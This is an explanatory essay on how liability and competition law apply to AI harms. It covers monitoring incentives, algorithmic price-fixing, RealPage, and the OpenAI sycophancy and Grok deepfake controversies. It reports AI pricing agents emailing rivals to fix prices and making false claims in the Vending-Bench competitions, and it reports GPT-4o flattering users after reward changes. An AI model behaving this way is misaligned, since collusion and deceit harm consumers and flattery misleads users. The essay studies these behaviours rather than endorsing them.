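The developer therefore declines to spend the $2 million on monitoring, which would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $200 million in assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. A larger fine would not help in either case, because a company with $100 million in assets loses the same amount whether it is billed $100 million or $5 billion.

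Legislators have several alternatives to a larger fine:

| Rule | What the developer saves each year by buying the monitoring | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for the full $500 million | $1 million | No |
| A $5 billion fine after an accident | $1 million | No |
| Liability, with minimum assets of $300 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Compulsory full insurance, if the insurer can check the monitoring | $5 million | Yes |
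| Compulsory full insurance, if the insurer can't check | Nothing | No |
| Liability, plus a duty to monitor and a certain fine of $1.5 million a year for failing to | $2.5 million | Yes |

The developer won't buy full insurance voluntarily. Without the monitoring, a fair premium would be 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year, while an uninsured developer expects to lose only $2 million a year. If the law makes insurance compulsory, the monitoring cuts the premium from $10 million to $5 million. The developer then gains by buying the monitoring, provided the insurer can tell that it has. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe that care. An insurer could easily confirm that the developer has monitoring software, but would find it harder to tell whether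 anyone investigates the alerts.

A minimum asset requirement, often called a capital requirement, doesn't depend on an insurer, but it could exclude a small company whose product does more good than harm. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) finds that excluding everyone who could not pay can still be best when companies can influence how large an accident is rather than how likely it is. This model may suit some AI agents, since a developer can often limit the damage by restricting an agent's permissions.

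A duty to monitor before and after release works on any developer that can pay the small fine for ignoring it. Skipping the monitoring saves the developer $2 million and adds $1 million to its expected losses, so a certain fine of just over $1 million a year would change its decision, but a $5 billion fine after the accident would not. Weil's punitive damages for near misses are also meant to charge companies before a catastrophe.

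But a regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to run. Developers usually know more about their own models than regulators do, which favours liability, but a model could cause more damage than any developer could pay for, which favours regulation. Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

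This argument for duties before release depends on the size of the harm, not on whether somebody meant it. A rich developer can pay for a $50 million accident, so liability gives it a reason to prevent one. The multiplier fails to deter a poor company that exploits people deliberately. If the chatbot company has only $30 million, it expects to pay at most $6 million for a feature that earns $8 million, even if a court would order it to pay $100 million.

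Intent matters more if prosecutors can threaten people rather than companies, because it is easier to identify the managers who approved an exploitative feature than the person responsible for an accident nobody foresaw. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) notes that fear of prison may influence someone who has too little money to fear a lawsuit.

### Care that courts cannot see

Under ideal conditions, negligence and strict liability lead companies to take the same amount of care. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of care minimises the total cost:

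*x* + *p(x)h*

Under strict liability, the company pays for both its care and any accident, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, a court that knows that level can require it. A company that meets the standard pays only for its care, *x*, and not for accidents, so it meets the standard and spends no more.

Courts can observe only some kinds of care. Shavell's example of care they can't observe is how often a driver checks the mirror. A court could confirm that the developer of the hotel agent ran a standard test for deception, but it would struggle to establish how persistently engineers looked for odd behaviour that no standard test covers. That extra effort does little to protect the developer under negligence, so strict liability gives it more reason to look. This matters most for emergent harm, where much of the useful work is looking for problems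 that nobody has yet described.

Negligence law also tends to excuse harms that a company could not have foreseen. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, think that some AI behaviour is legally unforeseeable and that strict liability for it would be too punitive. They propose a guarantee scheme, funded at least partly by the AI industry, for victims who have little hope of winning in court. Shavell's analysis suggests that if courts excuse unlikely harms, companies take too little care and have less reason to learn about the risks. Like any compensation fund, the scheme would correct this only if riskier companies paid more into it.

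Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when a company is moderately short of money and the court can see whether it took the precaution. Suppose the developer of the accident-prone agent has $150 million. Under strict liability, monitoring halves its expected losses from $3 million a year to $1.5 million. That saves less than the $2 million monitoring costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, monitoring removes its liability and saves all $3 million, so the developer buys it. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money rather than effort.

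Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows this with taxis. Careful taxi drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence these drivers owe nothing, so fares do not include the cost of the injuries, and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries, and people take fewer.

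Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, the hotel agent forges a letter once in 10,000 bookings and each forgery costs a hotel $750. The average harm is 7.5 cents a booking. A developer that pays for this harm will raise its price by about 7.5 cents, and customers who value the service at less than the new price will stop using it. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer doesn't pay for the harm, so it has no reason to raise its price, however many bookings the agent makes.

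Strict liability has the opposite weakness with victims. A hotel that expects full compensation has little reason to call the charity to check the letter. A court can address this by refusing compensation to careless hotels, but careful hotels would still have too little reason to limit how many relief-worker discounts they offer. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on the harm and each side's care can give both sides the right incentives. Strict liability is better when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's, which is probably true for an agent that can contact thousands of strangers a day.

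### Two firms and one harm

A common principle is that the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, should pay. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that this may be the developer or deployer for unpredictable failures, and the user for intentional misuse. They also show that the answer can be disputed. If someone relies on false medical advice from an AI system, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the advice, and the user could have checked it.

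The principle works for a simple bidding war between the two shopping agents. Either firm could cap its own agent's bids, but it would then lose some goods to the other. The firm that would lose less is the least-cost avoider.

But Shavell points out that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes either party could prevent the harm alone. Suppose instead that the agents can recognise a bidding war only if both send an identifying signal. Adding the signal would cost the first firm $250,000, because its software is old, and the second firm $50,000. Together they would spend $300,000 to prevent $400,000 of overpayments, so both should add it. Neither firm is the least-cost avoider, because neither can prevent the harm by itself.

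Strict liability may fail here. If the firms split the $400,000 equally, the first firm would rather pay $200,000 than spend $250,000 on the signal. The second firm then has no reason to add its own. Letting customers recover the full amount from either firm would help them get their money, but it would not change this calculation if the firms later split the bill.

A negligence rule does better if the court treats the signal as part of reasonable care. The second firm adds the signal for $50,000 to avoid liability. The first firm would then be the only careless one and owe the full $400,000, so it spends the $250,000. Shavell shows more generally that when injurers act independently, negligence can give each of them the right incentive, unlike strict liability that only divides the harm between them.

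But the court and both firms have to know about the signal. A court is unlikely to call a firm careless for not adopting a signal that its competitor doesn't use and no standard describes. A regulator could solve this by requiring both firms to add compatible signals before they launch their agents. The firms could also agree on a standard themselves, though competitors who coordinate how their agents bid might break competition law.

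A third company, the marketplace where the agents buy goods, may also be able to prevent the harm cheaply. It can see both sets of bids and could pause a sale after the same two agents had outbid each other ten times. The marketplace may earn more when prices rise, so it might not act voluntarily. A duty on the marketplace would be useful even though neither agent belongs to it, and Curl and Rozenshtein treat platforms as a separate target for regulation.

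### Hidden accidents, reporting and evidence

A company can also hide an accident. Suppose a developer discovers that a fault in its model has cost strangers $20 million, and outsiders have a one in five chance of finding out. The developer did not plan the harm, but it is now as likely to escape detection as the company with the exploitative chatbot feature, so the multiplier gives the same $100 million.

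If the developer owes $100 million even when it reports the fault itself, it will probably stay silent, because outsiders will probably never find out and silence therefore costs it only $20 million on average. Reducing every penalty to ordinary compensation would not help, because reporting would then cost $20 million and silence only $4 million. The law has to set lower damages for companies that report than for companies that hide. Under the formula, damages should equal the harm when a company reports it, because the probability of detection is then 100%. At $20 million the developer has no financial reason to prefer silence, and a small discount would make reporting cheaper.

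This does not help if the developer never looked for the fault. Strict liability gives the developer some reason to look, because it may have to pay damages whether or not it knew about the fault, and finding the fault early reduces the amount. But punitive damages that depend on what the developer knew would again give it a reason not to look, unless outside auditors run the tests.

There is little evidence on how AI companies respond to penalties. Curl and Rozenshtein report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI reached a $50 million settlement over its collection of people's photographs, but the settlement alone does not show whether Clearview or its competitors became more careful. Even for cars, which are involved in about half of American tort cases, Shavell thinks lawsuits may do little to make people drive more safely, because drivers already fear injury and prosecution.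 AI developers are unlikely to be injured by their own agents, so liability might influence them more than it influences drivers.

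## Price-fixing by agreement and price-fixing by learning algorithms

Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road both charge 10 cents a litre more than they would if they competed. The owners may have agreed on the price. They may rent the same pricing software, which receives confidential figures from both. Or each may run its own program, and the two programs may have learned from experience that price cuts reduce profits. Drivers pay the same extra 10 cents a litre in every case, which makes pricing a clear test of whether the origin of a harm should matter. Under competition law (antitrust law in the United States), an agreement between the owners is a serious offence, while prices that separate programs have learned are usually lawful. Courts and legislators are still deciding how to treat shared software.

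### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agreement between competitors is itself the violation, whether or not they carry it out. The station owners would have broken the law even if one of them went back on the deal that afternoon.

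If one owner merely watches the sign across the road and matches its price, there is no agreement. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices high this way. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes it as largely legal in the world's major economies, although it can do as much harm as an explicit deal. The paper attributes this tolerance to a belief that people can rarely keep tacit collusion going, because it is hard to settle on one of many possible high prices without talking. Tacit collusion is also harder to remedy than an explicit deal, because a judge can hardly order owners to stop noticing each other's prices.

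The agreement requirement is therefore different from an intent requirement. A gas station owner may hope that the station across the road won't cut its price, and even write this down, without breaking the law. Antitrust law excludes some deliberate conduct as well as nearly all pricing learned by algorithms.

### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that it helped landlords fix rents by sharing information through the software. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) calls the case one of the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors in this way.

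Suppose two landlords each have ten empty flats in the same neighbourhood and ask $2,000 a month. If neither knows about the other's empty flats, each has a reason to drop to $1,900 before the other does. If both send their leases and vacancies to the same company, its program can calculate that they would earn more by keeping the rent at $2,000, and recommend that to both. The landlords never speak to each other, and each can claim that they only followed the software's advice.

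The law firm Reed Smith calls the government's theory textbook antitrust because combining competitors' current and confidential data with a common pricing logic can suppress competition. The government also objected to features that discouraged price cuts and to RealPage meetings where competing landlords shared sensitive information.

In November 2025, RealPage and the government proposed a settlement to the court. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* lists its main terms, under which RealPage must:

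- train its models only on non-public data that is at least 12 months old;
- not model geographic effects narrower than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned prices between competing users;
- stop surveying the market for competitively sensitive information;
- not discuss pricing strategies, or trends based on non-public data, in meetings about the software;
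- accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against landlords.

RealPage must also stop using competitors' non-public data when the software recommends a rent. In the invented example, the program could no longer use data on both sets of empty flats. Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The settlement did not end lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

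These terms regulate the tool, so a monitor can check the age of the training data without finding out what any landlord intended. But the government's main claim required it to allege an agreement, and a settlement doesn't establish that it would have proved one. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, holding that the licences did not by themselves restrain competition between the hotels. That claim did not depend on pooled confidential data, which was central to the RealPage case.

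In June 2026, California drivers sued several petrol station operators, alleging that the operators used an AI tool from the company Kalibrate to coordinate prices with local competitors (Tyson, 2026, *California drivers accuse gas station operators of using AI*).

### How two programs learn to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs can reach high prices without sharing a tool, data or messages. Their simulated market has two firms that make similar products at a cost of 1 each (call it $1). Every round, both firms set a price, and customers choose one of the products or buy nothing. With 100 potential customers, firm 1 sells:

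100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two prices. The formula gives these approximate profits for a round:

| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge what a monopolist owning both would charge | $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

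When both firms charge $1.92, firm 1 gains $7 by undercutting firm 2 for one round if firm 2 doesn't react. If firm 2 responds with a price war that takes both firms to $1.47 for a round, firm 1 earns $12 less in that round than it would have at $1.92. The threat of a price war can therefore keep both firms at $1.92.

Each firm in the study leaves its pricing to *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a table of estimates. For each pair of prices in the last round (*s*) and each price it could charge now (*a*), it estimates *Q(s, a)*, the total profit it can expect from now on. After every round it corrects the estimate it has just used:

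new *Q(s, a)* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q(s, a)* + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × highest *Q* in the new situation)

The number *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* (0.95 in the study) sets how much later profits count. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as time passes. In a simplified version, punishment develops like this:

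1. Both programs begin by trying prices more or less at random, which fills their tables with rough estimates.
2. At some point both charge $1.92, and firm 1's program happens to try $1.66. It earns $41, so its estimate for undercutting rises.
3. In the next round, firm 2's program looks up what to do after being undercut. Staying at $1.92 has earned little in that situation and lower prices have earned more, so it cuts its price.
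4. Firm 1's profit falls. Since the formula counts the value of the situation that undercutting leads to, its estimate for undercutting eventually falls as well.
5. After many repetitions, undercutting has a lower estimate than staying at $1.92, and both programs stay there.

In the study, the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Two programs then earned about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist could make over competing firms, and four programs earned 56%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to high prices over several rounds. Neither program was coded to punish the other in this way.

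A firm may respond to a competitor's price cut with its own because it is losing customers, not to punish the competitor. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, re-ran the game and measured the difference. A firm that cares only about current profit responds with a cut 29% to 44% as large as its competitor's, whereas the Q-learning programs responded with cuts 130% as large. If one firm drops its price from $1.81 to $1.63, a firm that cares only about current profit would drop its own by 5 to 8 cents, while a Q-learning program would drop its price by about 23 cents at the measured rate.

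### How the wording of a prompt moves prices

Few shops could let a program experiment for hundreds of thousands of rounds, but language models don't need that experimentation because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put a GPT-4 agent in charge of each of two firms in the same market. In each round, each agent received the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

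The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. In both, they told the agent to explore different pricing strategies and to make maximising the user's long-run profit its top priority. In one, they added that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they suggested that it might try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

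Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. But the version that repeated the importance of profit led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The reminder about sales did not tell GPT-4 anything new, since agents without it gave the right answer when the researchers asked. A shopkeeper choosing between the two versions would have had no obvious reason to think either was worse for customers.

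To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. The researchers concluded that the agents set high prices partly to avoid price wars.

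Tran and Yu are more sceptical that language models enforce high prices in the way Q-learning programs do. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other agent's next moves in the two versions. Of nine language models that had received instructions but no special training in the game, only one punished price cuts. Some of the others were bad at pricing. When the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should not affect how prices compare with the monopoly level, prices from the model Qwen3-8B fell from far above that level to about equal to it.

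The exception was GPT-5.2 when given Fish and colleagues' instructions. On average it matched price cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like prices.

Whether pricing programs punish price cuts matters to a regulator because punishment can make high prices last. Without it, a firm can make money by undercutting its rivals, and the high prices may last only until a firm tries.

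But which situation a market is in can't be determined from prices alone. Tran and Yu trained small models against an opponent that copied their last price, and other small models against an opponent that kept undercutting them. Copies of either kind of model could earn the same cartel profits when they played each other. Only the models trained against the undercutter responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices, and this made cheating unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

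### The vending-machine competitions

Agents that can write to one another have a more direct way to raise prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs a competition called Vending-Bench Arena. Typically, four agents each start with $500 and run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock from suppliers, set their own prices, see each other's prices and can email their competitors. They are instructed to run their businesses profitably and are neither told to collude nor told not to.

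Li and colleagues used AI models and checks against the simulator's records to classify 2,583 of these emails, from 20 simulated years and 13 models. They counted 12.6% as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. About a fifth of the misaligned emails involved collusion, or roughly 70 emails (2.6% of the total). In one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, writing as "Charlie Downs", asked an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Claude said that several operators had been discussing prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone".

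Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar schemes, such as splitting products between competitors. It also broke 11 truces.

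No human planned these cartels, so for the firms they would be emergent harm. Yet they take the form that is easiest to deal with under antitrust law, because there is a written proposal and sometimes a written acceptance. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* suggests that prosecutors could readily use emails between two firms' chatbots as direct evidence of a conspiracy. A court would still have to decide whether an agent's email commits the firm. Companies are already liable when a sales manager fixes prices without the directors' knowledge, and it would be odd if they could avoid that liability by replacing the manager with a program.

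### From the laboratory to real markets

Critics doubt that these results would carry over to real markets, where costs differ, demand is uncertain, and competitors come and go. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier experiments typically used identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. It found that collusion between language models weakens when the agents differ as much as they usually would in practice. This suggests that learned collusion is a bigger worry when two petrol stations use nearly identical agents than when their agents have little in common. However, Fish and colleagues still found high prices when firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

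Supporters of certification reply that real markets also have features that help firms collude, such as predictable seasons and the same competitors year after year. They add that a regulator who dismissed simulations would have little other evidence, because nobody can measure collusive profits exactly in a real market without knowing the true demand. The second point is a reason to run better simulations, but it doesn't show that the existing ones are realistic.

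The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. Profit margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. A 2020 version of the study found a 28% increase in margins that began about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning not to compete.

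This is better evidence that pricing programs can weaken real competition than any simulation, but weaker evidence of how they do it, since the researchers could not inspect the software. If both stations bought their software from the same supplier, the result may be evidence of the effect of shared tools more than of independent learning.

Fish and colleagues also cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster than other firms. But a program could raise markups without collusion, by getting better at identifying customers who will pay more.

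### What a firm knows when it says "maximise profit"

A firm that tells a program to maximise profit gives it the same instruction that shareholders give managers. In the simulated market, a program maximises profit against a competitor that never reacts by undercutting it, so the instruction does not by itself call for high prices. A careful merchant might even ask the program first. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not. They point out that several merchants could all act in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

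The opposite answer is that the firm has set a goal that a capable program will often reach through collusion, and that it could easily have known this, since research showing that pricing programs can collude has been public for years. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes furthest, arguing that regulators should infer an intention to collude from the use of reasoning agents for pricing, unless the firm can show by tests that its agents compete. The paper reports that agents built on the model DeepSeek-R1 could still tend to collude even when their instructions forbade it. Whether a firm included such a ban would then be poor evidence for or against it, since a firm may leave the ban out without meaning harm, or include it and still do little to prevent collusion.

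Presuming intent seems to apply the word too broadly. The merchant who got ChatGPT's assurance did not intend to collude, and a law that presumes otherwise will be hard to defend in court. It is more accurate to call a firm careless if it never tested its program against a competitor's.

A firm's knowledge also changes over time. After six months, the merchant may see that margins have risen and that neither seller cuts prices any more. This is weak evidence that the merchant knows about collusion, because an effective pricing program could produce the same results. But if a firm's agent has been emailing competitors to propose prices, anyone who reads the sent messages can see the cartel. If managers read them and leave the agent running, the harm becomes deliberate exploitation. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, warned companies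 in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad added that a company cannot claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

### Rules about agreements, tools and outcomes

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to recommend or influence a price. The definition has no exception for public data, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, so it could cover two gas stations that use the same chatbot to set prices based on each other's signs. But using such a tool is illegal only if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or if the user coerces someone else to adopt the recommended price. Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that the act does not define "coerce".

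An earlier version of AB 325 relied more on states of mind. According to a California Assembly committee, it barred anyone from distributing such tools with the intent that others use them to set prices, and it applied to users who knew or should have known certain facts about the tool. The final law dropped these tests, and one commentary published by Mondaq argues that it probably prohibits little that was previously legal.

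Its effect on lawsuits may be larger. People who sue under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. A companion law also raised the maximum criminal fine for corporations to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

New York went further, but only for housing. A law in force since December 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that collects and analyses information from several landlords. The law in effect treats using the software as an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to show that the landlords had an understanding with one another. The landlord's state of mind still matters, although recklessness is enough.

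In Europe, the main question is still whether firms coordinated, but courts can infer this from fairly little evidence. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it or rebutted the presumption in some other way. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm set the price, because the firm controls the algorithm as it would an employee. Neither rule makes it illegal for separate programs to learn high prices without contact.

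British law has a similar ban on agreements. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in a 2018 working paper that competitors using the same pricing tool posed a more immediate risk than programs that learn to collude by themselves. But the Authority also has a power that is unusually well suited to learned collusion. If a market investigation finds that some feature of the market harms competition, the Authority can order firms to change how they operate, even if no firm has broken the law.

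| Rule | What triggers it | Does it reach separate programs that learn high prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement | No |
| EU Article 101 | An agreement or concerted practice | No, without some contact between firms |
| RealPage settlement | The design of one company's tool and the data it uses | No |
| California's AB 325 | A shared tool, plus conspiracy or coercion | No |
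| New York's rent law | A shared tool, plus knowledge or recklessness | No |
| UK market investigation | An adverse effect on competition | Yes, with orders to change but no fines |
| Proposed certification of agents | Use of a pricing agent that has not passed a test | Yes |

Only the New York law depends directly on what a firm knew. The other laws in force depend mostly on contact between firms, features of the tool, or the outcome. Legislators have focused on shared tools partly because a tool is easier to identify than an understanding between competitors. This approach would fail when firms use separate programs, because neither program looks unusual until it interacts with the other.

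Fining firms for high prices alone would cover every case, but prices can be high for innocent reasons, such as a town being too small for a third petrol station. Certification avoids this problem by testing how an agent behaves. Tran and Yu's experiments suggest that the examiner should force a competitor to cut its price and see whether the agent punishes it. Reading the agent's reasoning would not be enough, because the position paper found that researchers could steer agents towards collusion or competition without another language model noticing any difference in what the agents wrote. The test would also have to use several kinds of competitor, since an agent may compete with one and collude with another. That would be a heavy burden for a shop that asks a chatbot what to charge for candles, but not for a chain with a thousand petrol stations.

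A regulator could also limit the data pricing programs receive. The Q-learning programs can punish a price cut only because their tables include the competitor's last price. If they received only last month's average, they would have trouble responding to a cut that lasted a day. The RealPage settlement similarly limits training to old data. But a station whose program doesn't receive the price across the road also can't match a discount there, so the limit could reduce some ordinary competition as well as collusion.

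## Disputed incidents with chatbots, image generators and autonomous agents

Learned price-fixing is a fairly tidy problem, because drivers lose the same 10 cents a litre whatever the station owners intended. With chatbots, image generators and autonomous agents, the companies, victims and regulators often disagree about whether anyone chose the harm at all. Four questions help to sort out such cases:

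1. Who chose the goal that the system was pursuing?
2. Who could have foreseen the harm?
3. Who gained from it?
4. What did the organisation do once it knew?

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. A chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called *sycophancy*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

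OpenAI traces the model's sycophancy to training. It has the model write replies to prompts, rates them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

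Invented numbers illustrate how training could push a model towards flattery although nobody at the company asked for it. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for likely approval, while a flattering reply scores 5 for quality and 9 for approval. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If quality counts for only half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6, and training then favours flattery.

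Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and OpenAI says the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no release test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, so OpenAI was better prepared for third-party misuse than for emergent harm. It launched the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

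OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. By OpenAI's account, the harm was emergent and the company acted quickly once it recognised the problem. OpenAI has reasons to describe its own mistakes favourably, but its account includes facts that an opponent could use, especially the testers' doubts.

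On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, and that the company failed to adequately disclose risks it knew about (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

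State attorneys general have accused OpenAI of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct", according to the headline of Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). The states may be able to prove recklessness without proving wilfulness. Florida had already sued in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Fischer reports for the Associated Press that Florida accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. In the complaint, Florida uses OpenAI's own explanation of the April 2025 update against the company, according to PPC Land.

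All of these are allegations rather than findings. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply to the states, in which the company said that it has built protections for young users, such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. A small number could still spend hours a day on it, and they are probably most at risk. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why ChatGPT is so agreeable, which is central to whether the harm was deliberate.

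OpenAI and the states disagree partly about which period matters. OpenAI's account covers one update that it withdrew within days, while the states object to the general design of ChatGPT. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the newsletter theinnovationattorney, connects the two by explaining that OpenAI may have engaged in an unfair practice if it designed a product to win approval at the expense of accuracy and released it knowing about that conflict and without adequate testing.

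Knowledge is the hardest of these to prove. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. This suggests that OpenAI didn't want its models to flatter people but knew they might. According to the newsletter, OpenAI also retired several variants of GPT-4o in February 2026, specifically because of sycophancy. If OpenAI knew that those variants were still harming people after the April update was gone, it waited about nine months to act rather than a few days. Internal records could settle whether it knew. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records of how it keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

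Whether OpenAI gained from the flattery also depends on how long it lasted. The company benefits if people enjoy ChatGPT and use it more, but it can't have earned much from a few days of flattery. Flattery over many months would be a more plausible business strategy.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is the chatbot on X, Elon Musk's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give it a photo of a real person and ask it to undress that person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, says that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics studied images using 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women.

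X blamed users for the sexual deepfakes made with Grok. At the start of January, it announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X has a point, since a user requested each image, which makes the case third-party misuse from X's perspective.

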